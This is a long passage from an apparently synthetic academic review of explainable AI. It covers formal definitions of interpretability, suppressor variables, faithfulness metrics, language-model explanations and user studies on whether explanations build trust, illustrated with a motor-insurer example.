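Research on adversarial attacks gives another reason to define terms exactly. These attacks are changes to an image that are too small for people to see but make a model misclassify it. According to *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021), researchers proposed many defences before agreeing on what counted as an attack or what the attacker was allowed to know. Others soon showed that many of the defences did not work, and the field now tries to settle these points in advance.

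### Separating the numbers from their meaning

Palacio and colleagues try to do the same for XAI by splitting what people loosely call an explanation into parts. The insurer's £800 quote can illustrate them:

1. The explanandum is what needs explaining. It has to be a plain fact about the model, such as a weight or an output. Here it is the fact that the model returned £800 for this customer's details.
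2. The explanation is the process of describing such facts in a way that helps a person to understand something about them. Here it is the attribution algorithm.
3. The explanans is what the process produces, here the numbers 140, 90 and −30.
4. The interpretation assigns a meaning to those numbers, such as "compared with the average customer, your age added £140".

Anyone who proposes a method should then answer three questions. The "what" is the method's types of input and output. The "how" is the procedure that turns one into the other. The "why" concerns the interpretation, including whether it is causal or only correlational. Palacio and colleagues complain that most papers describe the procedure thoroughly and neglect the interpretation.

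*XAI Handbook* applies the scheme to LIME, to SHAP (an attribution method based on Shapley values) and to MDNet, a network that writes a diagnosis from images of bladder tissue. LIME and SHAP start from the model's input and prediction, and both return the weights of a linear formula. MDNet starts from the network's internal activity and returns, for each word of the diagnosis, a 14 × 14 grid of weights laid over the image. A LIME weight represents influence near the one input being explained, a SHAP weight represents an average contribution to the prediction, and an MDNet weight represents the network's "attention". According to the paper, none of the three supports a causal interpretation.

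The scheme makes an explanation's claim visible, but it doesn't test the claim. A well-defined function of true facts can explain nothing, as when someone adds up all the network's weights and multiplies the sum by the customer's age. Palacio and colleagues are therefore too quick to say that their definition guarantees fidelity on the grounds that an explanation maps true facts about the model through a well-defined function. They also call interpretations valid "as long as their statements cohere", so the false reason in case D would count as valid because it is coherent.

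Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, get closer to a test. They define an explanation as the result of interpreting some evidence in answer to a "why" question. For a model M with input x and prediction ŷ,

e = ξ(x, ŷ, M)

E = g(e, x, ŷ, M)

The function ξ extracts evidence e from the model, such as its gradients or attention weights. The function g is the interpretation, which turns the evidence into the explanation E. The figure of £140 is evidence, and the sentence about the customer's age is the explanation. Palacio and colleagues describe nearly the same parts but use the terms differently, placing the interpretation after the explanation.

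Rizzo and colleagues add that an interpretation is a hypothesis about the role evidence plays in the model, so it should be testable and state its dependent and independent variables. Testing matters because different internal processes can produce the same output. A model might tell zebras from salmon by their stripes and gills, or by the savannah and river in the background. Someone who sees the right answer and a few highlighted pixels can easily guess the wrong process, especially since people tend to explain machines as they explain each other, by beliefs and intentions.

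Under this account, an interpretation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model uses the evidence. Rizzo and colleagues also define the "explanatory potential" of evidence as how much of a model it can explain. This can be measured by the number of computational steps the evidence affects, or by how strongly it affects each one. They place all models on one scale of explainability, with no sharp line between intrinsically interpretable models and the rest, though they admit that no metric yet measures a model's position on it.

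### Interpretability as agreement between two calculations

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give a definition that one counterexample can refute. Let m be the model, h a function that represents the user's own reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's codes into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every possible input x,

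τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

Inference equivariance requires the answer to be the same whether the model computes it and somebody then translates it, or somebody translates the input and the user then works out the answer.

The short tree in case A shows how the test works. On the first route, the insurer's computer stores a customer as (1, 0, 1) and returns price band 3, which translates as £800. On the second route, the codes are first translated as "under 25, not in a high-claims area, a claim in the last three years", and the customer follows the tree to £800 herself. There are only eight possible combinations of codes, so she can check them all. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so if the routes agreed for six of the eight, the tree would be partly interpretable to her.

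Checking every input soon becomes impossible. A model with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible customers, or about 10³⁰. (Barbiero and colleagues say that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. It doesn't, since the usual estimate is around 10⁸⁰, but it is far too many to check.) Their solution is to find a small set of concepts C that contains everything in the inputs X that matters for the output Y:

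I(Y; X | C) = 0

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The equation means that once the concepts are known, the other inputs add no information. With ten yes-or-no concepts, there would be only 1,024 cases to check. A set of concepts that satisfies the equation can be hard to find, and Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that a model restricted to an incomplete set loses accuracy.

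A second difficulty is that a user can predict every output and still misunderstand the model. Suppose the model adds £150 for a young driver and £150 for a sports car. A user who had swapped the two labels would get every price right. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore treat correct prediction as necessary but not sufficient, and add three further conditions. The group revised the list again a few months later. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, require the following of a model f that works with concept scores c:

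- Concepts have the same meaning for the model and the user. If changing an object z into z′ raises the user's score for a concept, it must also raise the model's score: c(z′) > c(z).
- The output depends on nothing but the concepts. If c(z′) = c(z), then f(z′) = f(z).
- The model combines the concepts in a way the user can reason about. For a user who thinks in straight lines, this means that f(c) = ½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)] for every step δ.

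In the insurer example, the second condition fails if two customers match on every listed concept but receive different quotes. The third fails if the premium rises with the square of the mileage, because the average of the values at c − δ and c + δ is c² + δ² instead of c².

The conditions also define interpretability relative to a particular user. The January 2026 paper describes a model whose output is likely when exactly one of two inputs is present. A student who can only add up weighted inputs has no formula that fits the model. A researcher who can also add a term for both inputs being present has one that fits, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

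Like the requirement of provable correctness, both 2026 papers exclude ordinary feature attribution, and therefore case B. *The Standard Interpretable Model* does not credit decision trees with the three properties either, arguing that their inputs are only assumed to mean something to the user. That assumption is reasonable for the tree in case A, because "under 25" means the same to everyone, but it would not be for a tree that splits on single pixels.

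In less than a year, the user's ability to predict the model went from being the whole definition to being one of four conditions. It then stopped being a condition and became a further claim that user studies could refute. Such changes are normal for a young theory, but they are a reason not to copy any version of the definition into a regulation yet.

### Explaining the model or explaining the world

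A model can meet all these conditions and still mislead people. The example below is a variant of one that Haufe and colleagues use.

Suppose the insurer fits each car with a box that counts jolts. Harsh driving causes some of the jolts, and rough roads cause the others. Harsh drivers cost more in claims, while rough roads make no difference to claims. Let z stand for harsh driving and d for rough roads, both measured from the average customer in units worth £100, so that each has a mean of zero. The two are independent. The insurer wants to predict the cost of claims y from the jolt count x₁ and a road survey x₂:

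y = z

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

The exact predictor is x₁ − x₂, because (z + d) − d = z. A customer with z = 2 and d = 3 has x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, so the model predicts a cost of 2, or £200 above average.

A standard attribution multiplies each feature's weight by the distance of its value from the average, as in the £80 share for engine power. Here it gives +5 to x₁ and −3 to x₂, so the customer's note would read "plus £500 for jolts, minus £300 for rough roads". This describes the model faithfully, since the formula subtracts 3 and the shares add up to the £200.

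People on rough roads don't make cheaper claims, though the customer will probably take the note to mean that they do. The survey figure x₂ is d, the cost y is z, and the two are independent. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because it doesn't predict the target on its own but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that a suppressor does become informative once the other variable is known. Among drivers with five jolts, those on rougher roads have lower claim costs, because fewer of their jolts come from harsh driving.

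The note also suggests some bad advice. A customer who switched to a bumpier route to earn a bigger discount would add as many jolts to x₁ as to x₂, and the premium would not change. "Does this feature matter?" is really several questions:

| Question | Jolt count x₁ | Rough roads x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formula use it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it predict claims on its own? | Yes | No |
| Does editing only this entry in the customer's record change the output? | Yes | Yes |
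| Does changing it in the real world change the output? | Yes | No, because x₁ moves with it |
| Does changing it in the real world change the claims? | Not by tampering with the box | No |

Haufe and colleagues turn the second question into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. Let eⱼ be the importance that a method gives to feature xⱼ. The method has the property if

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ is not independent of y.

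The attribution above fails because it gives −3 to a feature that is independent of y, and many others fail too. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out by algebra what popular methods return for a simple classification problem with two features. Most of the methods they studied gave the suppressor some importance. Haufe and colleagues draw on this and earlier work to list methods that fail, including LIME, SHAP, permutation importance and the counterfactual explanations that Molnar prefers.

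One might hope to avoid the problem with the version of SHAP that takes correlations between features into account. If z and d follow normal distributions with equal variance, the best guess of z from x₁ = 5 alone is 2.5, and the best guess from x₂ alone is 0. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be revealed gives

share of x₁ = ½(2.5 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2.25

share of x₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2.5) = −0.25

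The suppressor's share is much smaller, but it isn't zero.

Using a simple model does not avoid this problem. Anyone who can subtract can always predict the output of x₁ − x₂, and the model meets the three conditions of Barbiero and colleagues if the user knows what x₁ and x₂ mean. But those conditions concern only the model, while the statistical association property concerns its subject matter. Haufe and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose.

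Haufe and colleagues imagine a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting the attribute, or it may be using it to remove a sex-related distortion from another feature, which makes the output less dependent on sex. The attribution can look the same in both cases, so an auditor could seriously misjudge the model.

The attribution of −3 is still not an error, because the formula uses x₂. A developer who wants to delete unused columns needs to know this, and a method that gave x₂ a zero would lead them to break the model. Haufe and colleagues recommend other methods for other questions, such as their Pattern method, which relates the output of a fitted linear model to one feature at a time. In this example the output is z, which is unrelated to x₂, so x₂ gets zero and x₁ does not. They also accept that the statistical association property is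 necessary but not sufficient for the purposes they discuss, and that regulators, physicians and developers need different explanations. A definition of XAI therefore has to make clear whether the model or the world is being explained. Of the seven general definitions in the previous section, only the one by Leue and colleagues is worded broadly enough to cover something outside the AI system.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges that the damage suppressors do in practice is hard to estimate and may vary widely between fields. Haufe and colleagues consider suppressors common and give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading.

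### Measures of faithfulness

Faithfulness is easier to define than to measure. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, or how convincing an interpretation is to people. Nobody has an independent record of a complex model's reasoning to compare with the explanation, so researchers use indirect measures of faithfulness.

The most common substitute is ablation, in which researchers remove or scramble a feature identified as important in the explanation and check whether the predictions get worse. In the jolt example, replacing x₂ with its average of zero leaves the prediction x₁ = 5 for a customer whose true cost is 2. Over all customers, the mean squared error rises from zero to the variance of d. Retraining the model without x₂ reduces the error, but with equal variances it is still half the variance of d. Ablation therefore confirms that x₂ is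 important, and an explanation in which x₂ is important passes as faithful.

Haufe and colleagues present this as a failure of the metrics. A fairer reading is that the metrics measure what the model relies on, and people misuse them as evidence about the world. But Haufe and colleagues also report that faithfulness metrics disagree about which explanation methods are best, which is a problem even when the metrics are used only to study the model. A developer can choose a metric on which a new method scores well, and an insurer that has to justify a price can choose whichever explanation suits it. A rule that requires "faithful" explanations would therefore have to specify which metric to use.

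Another proposal is to test explanation methods on artificial data, where researchers know the right answer because they built it in. One benchmark adds synthetic lesions to real brain scans, so the researchers know which pixels carry the signal. These tests can expose a bad method, but they can't show that a method that passes will also work on data the researchers didn't design.

### Explanations by and of language models

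Language models produce plausible text so easily that the difference between faithful and plausible explanations becomes harder to ignore. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions from human-written explanations. The generator learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing in its training ties the text to the decision. A judge who mistook such text for the reasoning behind a prediction of reoffending would be worse off than one with no explanation.

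*LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the distinction to language models, but its account of faithfulness is less clear. It describes a faithful explanation of a diagnosis as one that shows how symptoms and test results contributed to it, using patterns the model learned in training, "such as known associations between symptoms and conditions". But when a model uses a suppressor, the pattern it has learned can differ from a known association. For example, a model that uses age to correct a blood pressure reading has learned a pattern that is not an association between age and the disease. A faithful explanation would mention age, which a physician might well find implausible.

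The same distinction applies when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Rizzo and colleagues would call the written steps evidence, and "the model reached its answer by these steps" an interpretation that may be false. A second quote with a lower mileage would expose the false reason in case D. The insurer can also delete the sentence about mileage from the written reasoning and let the model continue. If the price stays the same, that sentence probably had little effect on the price.

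Passing such tests proves less than failing them, because the price may respond to mileage as stated and also to the customer's spelling, which is not in the written reasoning. To rule this out, the insurer would have to show that nothing outside the stated reasons affects the price, which is the second condition of *The Standard Interpretable Model*. One counterexample refutes this condition, but confirming it for free text would take an unmanageable number of trials.

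Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues try to build the condition into the language model instead. They trained small models on simple stories, with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the strictest version, every prediction must pass through 623 named concepts. This version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. They then added a second channel, called a residual, for information the concepts don't cover. Their preferred design prevents this channel from altering the part that works through concepts, and it came closest to the ordinary model.

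The abstract says that such models match ordinary ones "without making any compromise on interpretability", which overstates the results. In the experiments, the models closed most of the gap in perplexity, but with the residual switched off, the preferred design did about as badly as the strict one. Much of its fluency therefore comes from the residual, which nobody can read. The concepts still had an effect, because turning on a group of related concepts more than doubled the probability of the matching words. A small model trained on simple stories is weak evidence about large commercial systems, but it shows that researchers can build a model whose stated concepts take part in the computation.

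Researchers in mechanistic interpretability start with a trained network and try to work out which internal parts do what, as the specialists do in case E. According to *The Standard Interpretable Model*, these methods have none of its three properties in full. Some of these methods find features in the network without human labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature means and start again with every new version of the model. An account of a circuit, a group of internal parts that work together, covers only part of the computation, and the rest of the network can still influence the output.

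These criticisms are reasonable, but they partly follow from the choice of definition. The three conditions describe how a model must be built, which a description of an existing model cannot change. Under them, the forty-page report in case E would get no credit for being correct. It should count as an explanation of the mechanism it describes, provided it doesn't claim to cover the rest of the model.

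*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies standards that suit descriptions better. It asks whether the claims of a method are falsifiable, whether others can reproduce them, and whether they help to anticipate what a model will do:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (find features without labels) | Maybe | No | Maybe |
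| Concept bottleneck models (predict through named concepts) | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probing (tests whether a network's activity encodes a given property) | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four families of methods meets all three standards. The ratings are judgements of each family as a whole, so a particular study could do better or worse. The poor score for attention is a little harsh in one respect, because "This weight shows how much the word mattered" is a testable hypothesis on Rizzo and colleagues' account, even if it often turns out to be false.

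### Where the audience comes in

A common reply to this mathematics is that an explanation can be exactly right and still fail because its recipient misreads it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces some failures to how well the user understands the model's reasoning process, and finds it difficult to formalize what lets a person recognise a faithful explanation as accurate. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) argues that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible.

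They also make plausibility a precondition of intelligibility. This is risky because a bad model's true reasons may be implausible, and a customer needs to be able to learn that. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, since the user wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded to accept it.

Barbiero and colleagues reply to the claim that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability can exist. They say that three of their four conditions refer to a human user, so the definition can be the same everywhere while its results differ from person to person. This is a good answer to the charge that formal definitions ignore the audience. Their definition also matches the relational definition of Chazette and colleagues, with the user's reasoning h in place of the addressee.

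But somebody has to write down the function h. The January paper takes the user's way of reasoning as given, and the June paper assumes a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited computing power. A motor insurer would have such a specification for few of its customers. It could soundly prove that its tree is interpretable to anyone who can answer three yes-or-no questions and follow the branches, but the proof would not establish that a customer who skims the letter on a phone can do so.

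Barbiero and colleagues accept this division. They argue that researchers can check the formal properties without a user study once the premises about the user are fixed, but that choosing those premises and presenting the results call for studies with people. The division is useful as long as nobody reports the formal check as a full evaluation. Anyone who certifies a model as "formally interpretable" should describe the assumed user as prominently as the result.

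The first of Haufe and colleagues' six steps is to find out, through interviews and questionnaires, what stakeholders need to know. Researchers then turn those needs into a formal problem, design a method for it, analyse the method mathematically, test it on data with known answers, and improve secondary qualities such as robustness. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that no proof can show that the formal problem captures what the stakeholders meant. Asking people whether they like the resulting explanation cannot show this either, because an expert may reject a correct explanation that reveals a previously unknown pattern. In the jolt example, the customer who asks "why is my premium £200 above average?" probably wants to hear about her braking, and the insurer can find that out only by asking her.

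## Experiments on whether explanations produce trust

Researchers have asked thousands of people about explanations from AI systems, often to find out whether the explanations made them trust the system more. Many researchers expect that they do, an expectation that Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) call the Explainability-Trust-Hypothesis in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*. They quote a dozen papers that state it outright and five that are more cautious, saying only that explanations could help or that they help people reach an appropriate level of trust.

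Some definitions of explainable AI (XAI) also include the hypothesis that explanations produce trust. Emamirad and colleagues made users' trust a condition of success. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, name trust as an intended result of XAI and, after reviewing 58 user studies, list it as one of XAI's five effects. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, found that many of them assumed that explainability builds trust and rarely discussed whether the explanations were accurate.

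### Trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

Suppose the motor insurer's model recommends accepting or refusing each applicant, and an underwriter, the employee who decides whom to cover, can follow the recommendation or overrule it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines both her trust and the model's trustworthiness in terms of a "contract", meaning whatever the model is supposed to do, such as predicting claims correctly or not discriminating by race. The model is trustworthy if it is capable of keeping the contract. The underwriter trusts it if she believes that it is trustworthy and accepts being vulnerable to what it does, so an experiment in which nothing bad can happen to her does not measure trust.

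Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The underwriter might trust the model because its screens look professional. Good screens and good models often go together, since both cost money, so she may be right to rely on it. But her trust is unwarranted, because she would trust the model just as much if somebody secretly made its predictions worse. Jacovi and colleagues' test is to measure people's trust, change how good the model really is, and measure their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

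This is stricter than Gunning's "appropriately", which requires only that trust match reliability. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction, stating that warranted trust will mostly be appropriate but that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

Distrust can also be warranted. Jacovi and colleagues say one goal of XAI is to make users distrust a model that cannot perform its task. The Explainability-Trust-Hypothesis predicts the opposite effect.

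Kästner and colleagues argue that engineers should aim at trustworthiness rather than trust. Engineers have much more control over whether a system works than over whether people trust it, which also depends on advertising, past experience and what friends think. People are also unlikely to keep trusting a bad system once it starts to fail. Their moral argument seems the strongest. If a court uses a racist system to assess defendants, judges who trust it will do harm, and a system that works properly would be better even if nobody trusted it.

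Kästner and colleagues define trustworthiness more narrowly than Jacovi and colleagues do, by adding a condition about the person. A system is trustworthy to a person if it works properly and the person would be justified in believing so. A new cancer detector can therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. Explanations can supply the missing justification. They present this as a theoretical point that doesn't depend on how people actually react.

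Kästner and colleagues say that accurate explanations help people gain understanding, but one weakness of their definition is that it doesn't require explanations to be accurate. They use an internalist notion of justification, in which a belief is justified by what is available from the believer's own point of view. If a good model came with a convincing but false explanation, a customer might be justified in this sense in believing that the model works.

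### Four outcomes that studies often merge

Experiments on explanations measure at least four things:

- Reported trust is what people answer when a questionnaire asks how far they trust the system.
- Reliance is how often they follow its recommendations.
- Correct reliance is how often they follow the recommendations that are right and reject the ones that are wrong. Following a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.
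- Understanding is usually measured by what people can do, for example whether they can predict the model's output for a new case.

These can move in different directions. In the invented figures below, the underwriter decides on 100 applicants, and the model's recommendation is right for 80 of them. She works first without explanations, then with reassuring ones that make every recommendation sound sensible, and finally with revealing ones that show which facts the model used.

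| | No explanation | Reassuring | Revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 72 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 8 | 16 | 3 |
| Reliance, out of 100 | 80 | 92 | 75 |
| Correct reliance, out of 100 | 84 | 80 | 89 |
| Model outputs predicted, out of 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

With reassuring explanations, the underwriter follows 76 right recommendations and rejects 4 wrong ones, so she decides 80 cases correctly, compared with 84 (72 + 12) without explanations. She reports more trust and relies on the model more, but her decisions are worse, and no better than if she had accepted every recommendation unread. With revealing explanations, she trusts the model less but decides 89 cases correctly, so researchers who measured only trust would recommend the reassuring explanations even though they lead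 to worse decisions.

Researchers often blur these outcomes. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 articles, describe an earlier classification that puts trust and reliance in one category. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) makes trustworthiness the primary objective of explainability, but a few lines later gives the aim as explanations that let users "comprehend and trust" the decisions. These aims differ, because an insurer could achieve the second without improving its model.

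### Showing people the inside of a model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model much like the insurer's formula with its £2 per unit of horsepower.

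The model used either two or eight features of a flat. Some participants saw its coefficients, for example $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only a black box. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the transparent two-feature model were much better at predicting its outputs, by close to one standard deviation in the first two experiments, judging by the test statistics. So transparency did help people understand the model, at least when it was simple. It did not make them follow the model more closely on ordinary flats, although they would have done better by following it.

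The researchers also included flats that the model badly overpriced, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. For these flats, the clear model sometimes hindered participants. The table gives differences measured in standard deviations. Those in the last column come from the reported test statistics and are approximate.

| Experiment | Participants | Extra confidence in the clear two-feature model | Effect of seeing the coefficients on correcting a large error |
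|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | 0.23 | Worse by about 0.2 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | 0.07, not significant | Worse by about 0.3 |
| 3. Participants guess before seeing the model | 1,000 | Not asked | No significant difference |
| 4. Some participants get a warning | 800 | Not compared | Worse by about 0.4, or no significant difference with the warning |

In the first experiment, people said they were more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow it any more closely. If the researchers had used only a questionnaire, they might have concluded that transparency increased trust.

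The third experiment used a finer measure of reliance called weight of advice. If a person first guesses u₁, then sees the model's prediction m and changes the guess to u₂, the weight of advice is

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Someone who guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between a clear, small model and an opaque, large one.

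Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. People busy with coefficients may fail to notice that a flat has three bathrooms and one bedroom. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out the odd layout removed the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients, which supports this explanation. The harm therefore seems to come from how and when people see the coefficients, and the experiments don't show that transparency generally makes people worse at spotting errors.

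### Explanations and team performance

Before 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these experiments the AI was far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. With a gap this large, anything that makes people follow the AI's advice will raise their score, so the improvement does not show that they learned when to trust it.

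Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words highlighted using LIME, and for the law school questions it was a short argument written by an expert.

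On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when the AI showed only its confidence and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. Each group had about 100 people, so highlighting is unlikely to have a benefit of more than one percentage point. On the other two tasks, explanations also brought no significant improvement over showing confidence alone.

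The small net effect combined two opposite effects. Explaining only the recommended answer tended to help when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and law school questions it made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. This matches the pattern in the "reassuring" column above, but is weaker. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on that task themselves and learned to rely on it less.

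They also showed people arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its recommendations less often in these cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because people can doubt a recommendation without knowing the right answer.

Participants' opinions of the AI's assistance were a poor guide to their accuracy. On the law school questions, 63% of those who saw these adaptive explanations called the assistance useful, against 45% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the two groups were almost equally accurate.

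### False explanations that raise trust and true ones that lower it

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied explanations designed to mislead, whereas the experiments described so far used explanations meant to be honest. They point out that an explanation can have high fidelity, meaning it closely matches the model's behaviour, and still hide the model's biases.

The insurer could do this quite easily. Suppose its model charges people more because of their nationality, and nationality is closely linked to postcode. A simple set of rules about postcodes might then reproduce nearly all the prices without mentioning nationality. Lakkaraju and Bastani report that, in a user study, misleading explanations could manipulate domain experts' trust in a problematic model.

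*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) proposes a way of training models so that post hoc explanations fit them better. Citing Lakkaraju and Bastani's warning, the study did not ask participants about trust and instead counted the steps they needed to finish a task using the explanations. Participants needed 8.0 steps on average when the model was trained with the new method and 11.5 when it was not.

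There is also evidence that explanations can reduce trust. Kästner and colleagues cite one experiment in which too much information reduced trust, and another in which explanations either lowered it or made no difference. They say an explanation might fail to increase trust because the person already trusts the system completely, can't understand or use the explanation, or learns from it that the system has a problem.

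In the last of these cases the explanation has worked. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate trust, similarly argues that researchers who expect explanations to increase trust consider only how they help people recognise correct predictions. Explanations can also help people recognise wrong ones.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. They found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.22. Squaring the correlation gives 0.04, so differences in explainability are associated with about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale in their paper.

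The studies' results also vary widely around the average, and about 78% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. The variance that Atf and Lewis report suggests that the true correlation in a new setting would usually lie between about 0 and 0.4, so explanations may do almost nothing for trust in one application and a fair amount in another.

The correlation also does not show that explanations caused the trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and if the same people also rate how explainable the system seems, those who like it may rate it highly on both. Atf and Lewis describe a Vienna project in which residents helped design a tool that showed their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the tool mainly because researchers, rather than a company, had made it. The meta-analysis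 focuses on non-generative AI and covers trust, not whether people rely on AI correctly.

Unwarranted trust is a greater concern with language models because they can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found people relied too much on AI predictions when they read natural-language explanations supporting them, since they tended to believe plausible text without checking it closely. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), on AI advice for evaluating tutors' feedback, cites earlier work in which most people who saw a correct decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the decision. People were more suspicious when a visual explanation contradicted a written one.

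In *Show me the evidence*, a 2026 experiment on fact-checking, participants could consult the AI's verdict, its plain-language explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice. They also used its explanations slightly more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence slightly less often (−0.29). One participant who didn't trust the AI said they "had to check what it claimed". These correlations come from one experiment, and each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation, but they fit the worry that people who trust a system stop checking it.

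*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same figures but calls the trust questionnaire a measure of "subjective reliance". This label makes the finding that people with more trust followed more advice sound circular, as if it meant that people with more reliance relied more. The finding is still informative, because answering a questionnaire and following advice are different things.

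Explanations sometimes help people rely on AI correctly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with AI systems. The AI's stated confidence poorly predicted whether people switched their answers, but the quality of an explanation substantially changed its effect. The paper also summarises two earlier experiments. In one, explanations that showed where and why the AI might fail improved people's decisions. In the other, people relied less on wrong advice when they had to engage with the explanation before deciding.

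*Adjust for Trust* proposes giving supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low. The hypothesis is that this would reduce under-reliance without an equal increase in over-reliance. A test of this idea should count the two errors separately, because a single trust score cannot distinguish them.

### What short online tasks leave open

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid every participant in an experiment the same amount, so nobody lost anything by getting a price wrong. Jacovi and colleagues define trust so strictly that these participants had no occasion to trust the model, and they say that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. The participants' behaviour is still evidence about reliance, but people may behave differently when a mistake harms a patient's health or loses an underwriter their job.

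Bansal and colleagues paid participants five cents for each correct review, plus a bonus for high scores. But participants spent only about 17 seconds on a review and 13 minutes on the whole job, which left little time to learn how the system fails. They also found out after every review whether they had been right, whereas an underwriter may wait a year to see whether a driver makes a claim. Long experience might make explanations more useful to the underwriter, or it might lead her to stop reading them.

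Most participants in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Bansal and their colleagues had no special training for the task. Specialists might use explanations better, but Lakkaraju and Bastani's results don't support this. Jacovi and colleagues also cite research in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust.

These experiments are also limited to people who receive advice and then decide. The insurer's customer receives a price and doesn't choose whether to follow the model, so over-reliance and under-reliance hardly apply to her. The insurer can therefore learn little from these experiments about how its letters affect customers.

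### Whether trust belongs in the definition

These limits make it hard to say how often explanations increase trust, or for whom. They matter much less for the definition of explainable AI, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that explanation and trust don't always occur together.

In Case D, the customer is satisfied with the false reason about her mileage, and the true one, her postcode, might have made her trust the insurer less. So trust cannot be the defining feature. Requiring both trust and accuracy would not help either, since the true answer would still fail the trust condition.

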